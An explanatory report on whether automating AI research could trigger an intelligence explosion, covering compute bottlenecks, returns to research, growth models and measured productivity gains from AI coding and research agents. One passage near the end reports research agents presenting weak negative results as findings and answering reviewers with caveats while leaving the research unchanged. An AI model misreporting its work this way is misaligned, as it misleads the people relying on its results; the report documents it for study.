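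One reason to expect weaker bottlenecks is that the factory study measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A more capable researcher can stop a failing experiment early, get an answer from a smaller model or notice that an old result already settles the question. Each of these saves computing power for other work. The ratio of workers to machines in the factories also varied only about twofold, so the study provides little evidence about a 64-fold change.

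Producers also need time to reorganise. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that extra workers are of little use at first because the existing machines and methods suit a smaller workforce, and that people later invent methods that make better use of the extra workers. Forethought adds that AI researchers who think very fast might adapt in only days or weeks. For example, they could concentrate on improving the instructions and tools they give to existing models, which takes much less computing power than training new ones.

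If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, a company can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that companies use the savings to build larger models rather than to run more of these experiments. But the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the number of such experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If they were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign of that.

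This is a good argument against a σ of 0. It is weaker against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and could have hidden some of the effect. Forethought also bases its view that the ceiling is above 10 partly on conversations with AI researchers, but two of the five it interviewed expected 900 times the labour to produce overall gains of little more than 3 at most. Forethought accepts that the bottleneck could take effect much sooner than it expects.

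### Tests with AI researchers

Experiments with AI agents have begun to test whether more reasoning can replace computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, using a compute multiplier that is higher for systems that get more out of the computing power they use. The multiplier for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose as the model did more reasoning. A version set up to reason even longer used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently as Opus 5 at its highest ordinary setting, but the uncertainty range was 0.86 to 2.18, so it may have been no better. It also cost 53% more in total. More reasoning seems to help, but the test can't yet show how much computing power it can replace.

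*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips for eight research projects, with a matching budget, and ran each project three times. The average review score of the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to poor experimental design and concludes that computing power wasn't the limit. That may be true only of weak researchers, since a good researcher with many experiments waiting to run might benefit from more computing power.

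AI researchers also need chips to run on. The scenario in Forethought's interviews gave the 30 copies of each employee their own computing power, on top of what the company used for experiments. A real company would have to divide its chips between the two, so running 64 times as much AI thinking may leave less computing for testing the ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the computing for AI researchers, experiments and training as separate inputs, any of which could run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how well AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, and how a company would divide its chips among the three uses.

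Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a lack of good data to slow AI down, and others who argue that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the data it has. One of Forethought's interviewees thought robotics was already severely short of real-world data, and advised using the extra thinking to build laboratories that could deliver physical results faster.

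### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei gives a more general list of factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, starting with the speed of the outside world. He thinks a project such as curing cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time, however capable the researcher is.

The next limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same results. He also lists intrinsic complexity, including that of chaotic systems, which nobody can predict far ahead. Another limit is constraints from humans, including the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last limit is the laws of physics, which restrict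 things like how many transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects only the laws of physics to stay completely fixed. Over a few years, a biologist who needs results from live animals has to wait for them, but over a longer period AI might develop a way to get the same information from cells in a dish. It might also help physicists build a larger accelerator, or help governments improve the system of clinical trials. Amodei thinks the other limits will greatly restrict what AI can do at first, and that AI will gradually find ways around them without removing them entirely.

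AI can't perform clinical trials, but a more effective drug can shorten them. Amodei blames much of their length on weak drugs, since the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and doctors need many patients to detect such a small benefit. The number of patients needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many patients, and one with eight times the effect needs about a sixty-fourth. Smaller trials recruit faster, though doctors still have to follow each patient long enough to see whether the drug works. The mRNA Covid vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, which Amodei still considers too slow.

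He forecasts a tenfold gain in biology, rather than a hundredfold one, because he expects some limits to remain. To make 100 years of progress in one year, scientists would have to get a great many things right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. They can run many projects at once, but each project has to go through some minimum number of rounds. He finds 1,000 years of progress in a decade easier to imagine than 100 years of progress in one year.

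Amodei doesn't estimate how quickly each limit would loosen, which matters more to the cancer laboratory than how many limits he lists. If AI needs ten years to develop a substitute for animal experiments that regulators will accept, the laboratory's next drug won't benefit, but a drug it starts in the 2040s might skip animal experiments.

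## Harder ideas and self-reinforcing progress

Suppose every cancer laboratory in the world buys the same AI systems, so that the whole field has 16 times its old research effort. The limits on thinking speed, numbers and experiments determine how much faster treatments improve in the first year. By the tenth year, researchers will have found the easiest drugs to discover, and the next ones will take more work.

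### Falling research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. The industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep up that pace, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

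They found a similar decline in cancer research. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. It had been rising before the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Ideas may have become harder to find, but these figures also reflect a second effect, since 18 times as many researchers would duplicate more of each other's work.

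### The growth equation

Economists separate the two effects with the equation that Erdil and colleagues tried to fit to US data. Leaving out the constant, it says that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is the level of the technology, λ is the parallel exponent and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. R is research effort, and dA/dt is how much the technology improves per year. In words, the yearly improvement depends on how good the technology already is and how much research people do. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

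growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could improve the technology by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the technology becomes twice as good.

The returns to research are r = λ/β, the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When both grow steadily, we can estimate r without knowing λ or β by dividing the technology's growth rate by that of research effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips is about 5. For the US economy, the growth rates that Erdil and colleagues used give an r of about 0.27. Research productivity can fall a long way even in a field where r is high. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but each doubling of the transistor count needed only about 15% more research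 effort than the last.

Now suppose research effort jumps N-fold and stays there. Growth is N^λ times as fast at first. It slows as the technology improves, and returns to its earlier rate once A^β has also risen N^λ-fold. By then the technology has improved by a factor of

N^(λ/β) = N^r

| Returns to research (r) | Improvement before growth is back to its earlier rate, N = 16 | The same, N = 64 |
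|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (US economy) | 2.1 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 64 times |
| 1.2 | 28 times | 147 times |
| 5 (computer chips) | 1 million times | 1 billion times |

After that, growth keeps slowing unless research effort rises again.

For example, suppose a technology improves by 10% a year, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. With 16 times the research effort, growth is four times as fast at first and takes about eight years to fall back to 10%. By then the technology is four times as good, which would have taken 14 or 15 years at a steady 10%. With 64 times the effort, growth is eight times as fast at first and takes about nine years to fall back, only slightly longer. By then the technology is eight times as good, which would otherwise have taken about 22 years.

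### When AI does the research on AI

If AI systems do all the research on AI software, each improvement adds to the research effort, whereas a better cancer drug doesn't make the people who discovered it better researchers. Software that needs half as much computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, the extra researchers don't fully offset the rising difficulty, and progress slows.

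Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary company. The company starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the company's software. The company then has two AI researchers, but the next doubling needs more papers. The table extends the example to 16 and 64 researchers.

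| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Time until the company has 16 AI researchers | Time until it has 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as for the last | 0.63 | 16 months | 42 months |
| Twice as many | 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.71 | 5.5 months | 6.6 months |

Going from 16 researchers to 64 takes over two years in the top row and about five weeks in the bottom one. In the bottom row, the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months, which can't happen. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits.

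Better researchers can make progress much faster without making it self-reinforcing. If every AI researcher in the example wrote 16 papers a month, all the times in the table would be a sixteenth as long, but each doubling in the top row would still take 50% longer than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. In its simplest model, raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. So an AI 16 times as capable as a human researcher might or might not produce one 64 times as capable.

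Progress can also be fast even as it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The company's software is then 16 times as good after about 200 days and 64 times as good after about 14 months.

### Estimates of r for AI software

We can estimate r before AI takes over AI research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research on it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan within fixed constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for AI that learns by trial and error. The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that such data leave out, Eth and Davidson thought r was probably between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2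 for a company whose hardware stays fixed.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the Forethought paper that used a parallel exponent of 0.6. They started with image recognition and made five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more able | 2.8 |
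| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before AI can do all AI research | 1.2 |

They consider values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible and think there is about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. The individual adjustments range from doubling r to cutting it almost in half, so the final estimate of 1.2 depends at least as much on judgement as on the measured 1.4.

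Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best it can be. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to get there, and progress then begins to slow. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress will.

Even while r is 1.2, progress speeds up only gently in their model, because parallel work brings diminishing returns and experiments can't use more computing power. Each doubling of software quality takes about 3% less time than the last. If r stayed at 1.2 after an eightfold first jump, their central estimate, software would be 16 times as good after about six weeks and 64 times as good after about nine. If r were 0.6, these gains would take about eight weeks and 14 weeks. The size of the first jump, which they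 put between twofold and 32-fold, therefore matters more for the first 64-fold gain than whether r is above 1, though r matters more for much larger gains.

### How to measure the research effort

Most of these estimates of r measure research effort by counting people or their papers. Over the same period, researchers also got far more computing power, which may explain much of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If each input contributes in proportion to what companies spend on it, doubling AI labour without adding computing power raises research effort by only a third of a doubling. The value of r that applies to the feedback loop is then only a third as large.

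This would change the forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, so progress would fade in all three areas. Davidson and Houlden allow for fixed computing power, but their adjustment for experiments reduces r only from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three at that step and kept their other adjustments, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

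Dividing by three could also be wrong, because it assumes that labour can partly replace computing power, and to the same degree however much labour there is. If labour can't replace computing power at all, the loop stops whatever the value of r. If labour can replace it easily, the divisor should be smaller than three. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results leave both possibilities open.

Deciding whose research to count is also hard. Modern language models use residual connections, a technique from image recognition, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the work behind language models. Research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them, so counting it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

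Estimates of how fast the software improves differ even more. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, including computing power, triples each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, r is 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of developing AI. The lowest would give an r of 0.37 and the highest an r of 2.1.

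### Capability and efficiency

Using a single r means treating better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

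In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, and progress then depends on the people who do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks and gets no additional AI labour.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon and how long METR's tasks take people. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, an AI with 16 times today's horizon would leave people with 2.6% of the work that only they can do now, and one with 64 times the horizon would leave 0.4%. This assumes that the lengths of METR's tasks are typical of AI research, and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon.

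Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs in 200,000 simulations, progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

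The model treats an AI that does a task better than any human only as a more efficient way of doing that task, so superhuman research taste might sustain an acceleration that the model rules out. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which could prevent an acceleration even when the model allows one.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only when those 4.5 points also double the productivity of AI research, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since companies started using coding agents.

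At a gain of 9% per point, algorithms 16 times as efficient would make AI research about five times as productive, and algorithms 64 times as efficient would make it about 11 times as productive. For the loop to sustain itself, productivity would have to rise 16-fold and 64-fold, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point is rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

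Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose an AI model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process 16 times as efficient makes the whole model 1.9 times as efficient, and even a 64-fold improvement wouldn't quite double the model's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with algorithms that take little computing power to test, so early results from those algorithms could make the loop look stronger than it is.

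These calculations hold the number of chips fixed, so they probably underestimate AI progress as a whole. Companies earn more revenue from more capable AI, and they can spend it on chips and data. This second loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build, but it could sustain an acceleration that software progress alone could not.

Chan and colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that the productivity gains from AI haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They calculate that if AI took over all AI research and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

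That forecast uses the values of r before any division by three, and assumes that no other bottleneck appears. Training time alone could be a bottleneck, since the largest training runs can take three months or more. A company that wanted a new generation of AI every five weeks would have to train models faster or keep improving the same one. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for Forethought's conclusions.

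### Effects outside AI research

Faster AI research might do little for cancer patients. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that make algorithms more efficient from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. An AI that works on algorithms can often test a change quickly and learn from the result. But in biology, Chan and colleagues point out, AI might have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. AI could therefore become much better at improving AI but only slightly better at predicting which drugs are toxic.

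Even if the gains carry over, faster thinking alone won't help the cancer laboratory much, since going from 16 to 64 times human speed saves it only about two months. It would gain more if the new systems also chose better drugs to test. But the r of cancer research would determine how far treatment improved before progress slowed again, and the falling number of years of life saved per trial suggests that r may be low.

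## What AI systems have added to research output so far

AI companies have probably handed over more of their research to AI than anyone else has. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

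The speed-up therefore rose about 17-fold in eleven months, but Anthropic's research as a whole sped up far less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and hadn't crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. In August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

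### How both figures can be true

The test measures how long the code takes to run. If it originally took an hour, it takes 20 minutes when it is 3 times as fast, 15 minutes when it is 4 times as fast and 69 seconds when it is 52 times as fast. The first threefold speedup saves 40 minutes, and going from 3 to 52 times as fast saves less than 19 more. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for code like this, then by Amdahl's law, making the code 3 times as fast speeds up the project by 7%, and making it 52 times as fast speeds it up by 11%.

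The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain isn't a real-world training speed-up, and that comparisons on the same code are more informative. Mythos Preview's version runs 13 times as fast as the skilled person's. To write a version 16 times as fast as the person's, a model would have to make the original code 64 times as fast. Even that wouldn't make it 16 times as good a programmer, because the person stopped after a day at most.

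Anthropic's other measures come closer to finished research and show smaller gains. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as many lines of code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

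Some of the extra work waits for people. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

Other work is worth less than the time it would have taken a person. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is 48 times as long as a month. But Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

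Anthropic measured its own gains, and it has mixed incentives. Large gains help it sell Claude, but crossing a threshold in its safety policy could bring stricter requirements. METR reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and saw unpublished evidence, including some results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. Other researchers can't check that evidence, and the review came before the August estimate.

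### METR's trials with programmers

METR has tried to measure the effect of AI on programmers independently in two randomized trials (METR, 2026). Experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

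The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, which makes them 1.22 times as fast. The 47 new participants took 4% less time. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI might have made no difference or slowed developers slightly.

METR considers the second trial unreliable, probably because it left out the tasks on which AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. It was also hard to time developers who worked on something else while an agent was running.

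*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's explanation, since developers had most reason to hold back those tasks.

A different method gave much larger figures. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff actually spent, depending on the person. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. They cover only work done with the agent, some of which may not have been worth doing by hand.

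METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much faster they were working with AI and how much more value they were creating. The two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but if the display is merely convenient, they have gained much less than a week of useful work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, so even the value figures may be too high.

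### More code at one company

METR's trials timed single tasks, but a company's records can show whether the time saved leads to more finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose head of technology announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been added to the shared version.

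He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among that developer's colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. They couldn't simply compare people who used AI with people who didn't, because the early users had already been more productive.

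At the company He et al. studied, the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In their main estimate, they attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI. The rest of the increase comes from changes that affected everyone at about the same time. Some of these changes may also have been due to AI, since better models reached the whole company at once, and the method can't separate that effect from other changes.

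Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but the rise in older projects was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

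Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Output therefore grew much less than the amount of AI work did, though the extra spending may still have been worthwhile, because developers earn far more than $856 a month.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. It relied partly on AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

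If much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, the company lost little by dropping it. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring. But faults can take months to appear, and He and colleagues didn't measure how valuable the new code was. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

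AI developers may be reducing human review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

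### From code to released software

Other people can't use a program until its developers release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of new versions. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Private AI use in the comparison group would have hidden part of AI's effect, and it was less likely in the earlier year.

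They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete whole tasks alone. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request usually contains one or more commits.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple |
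|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone more than tripled the lines of code people wrote but raised releases by only 10%. Agents that worked alongside the developer multiplied lines of code by 8.4 and raised releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which corresponds to a bottleneck parameter (θ) of −3. This is a stronger bottleneck than the −1 Jones considers typical of research. If AI's output and human effort have equal weight at a stage, and human effort stays the same, doubling AI's output raises the result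 by 21%. Sixteen times as much AI output raises it by 26%, and 64 times as much adds almost nothing further.

Other explanations could account for part of the gap. A release may contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would not measure. Some teams release new versions on a fixed schedule, however much code they have written. 17 times as many lines may not mean 17 times as much useful code, if AI uses more lines than people do for the same task.

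App store data make it less likely that the count of releases misses a large benefit. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Releases of new apps have risen since mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four. Either the additional apps are mostly poor or people take time to find good ones, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which might have benefited more.

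### Research with a fixed goal

Researchers often have to decide which question to ask, whereas software firms usually know what they want to build. When people choose the question and the measure of success, AI can do very well. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which a group of Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents reached 97%.

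The agents scored about 4.2 times as high as the humans, and the maximum possible was about 4.3 times. The agents worked for 800 hours in total. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as long and gained fewer percentage points per hour. This isn't a fair test of efficiency, because the last points were probably harder to get than the first, but the agents' advantage may have come more from their number than their quality. They were cheap, using about $18,000 of computing in all. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells.

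Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in someone else's research. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

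These were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind is, so the test is better evidence of improvement over time than of how Claude compares with people.

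### Research on open questions

Scientists often judge research by whether a good journal or conference accepts it, and reviewers have accepted a few papers written largely by AI. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality, because developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because peer review is partly random. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

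In a different test, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control a language model's personality. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

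The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers. This part went better than most of Kirgis's collaborators had predicted, as they had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The team was impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled the team's own.

But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, given up on them too soon, and then presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their thinking budget.

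An agent 16 times as fast would have settled on that method in 19 minutes, and one 64 times as fast in less than five. More money wouldn't have helped either, because the agents didn't spend what they had. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and kept rejecting the drafts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan have argued for years that people overestimate AI, but they published the reviews so that others could judge. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues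 plan to test some of them.

Anthropic argues that such failures may not matter much for AI research. It says big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and by August the company still didn't think its research was twice as fast. Either the remaining human work matters more than Anthropic suggests, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, is slowing the research.

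Mathematics may lose less between idea and finished result. When an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, nobody had to run an experiment, and people could check the answer far faster than they could have found it. When a computer can check a proof, even review takes little human time, but mathematicians still have to understand the result and decide whether it matters.

### What the figures imply for 16 and 64

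Several of these studies measure the same work at two stages, so we can estimate how much of a gain at the earlier stage carries over to the later one. We assume that the later gain is the earlier gain raised to a fixed power. The table shows the later gains this gives for 16-fold and 64-fold gains at the earlier stage.

| Earlier gain | Later gain | Power | Later gain if the earlier one is 16 | Later gain if it is 64 |
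|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 times the lines of code (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times the releases | 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 times the commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times the releases | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 times the speed (METR's survey) | 1.4 to 2 times the value | 0.31 to 0.63 | 2.3 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 13.8 |
| 4 times the output per person (Anthropic) | Less than 2 times the pace of research | Below 0.5 | Below 4 | Below 8 |

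The estimates vary greatly with the choice of the earlier measure. Demirer and colleagues' two rows end with the same releases, but counting commits instead of lines nearly doubles the estimate for 64. Commits are probably the better guide, because a line of code is worth little on its own. The last row depends on the staff poll. If Anthropic's researchers produced 2.5 times as much, not 4 times, the power could be as high as 0.76, and the limits would rise to about 8 and 23.

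The rows support the view that 64 times as much work would bring several times the progress, unless a bottleneck as strong as the one Demirer and colleagues estimate stops the gain earlier. None of them supports a one-for-one conversion, in which 16 times as much work brings 16 times the progress.

These powers describe AI that does part of the work while people choose the problems and check the results. They could be far too low for an AI that also took over those jobs, since gains in Jones's model are much larger once machines do people's tasks. The company that He and colleagues studied has already handed part of its reviewing to AI.

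The powers could also be too high. A much more capable AI might produce work that is harder to check, so reviewers would need more time for each result. The effect of better judgement is the largest unknown. Kirgis's agents had too little judgement for their research to succeed, so we can't learn from them how much an AI with 16 times a typical researcher's taste would achieve.

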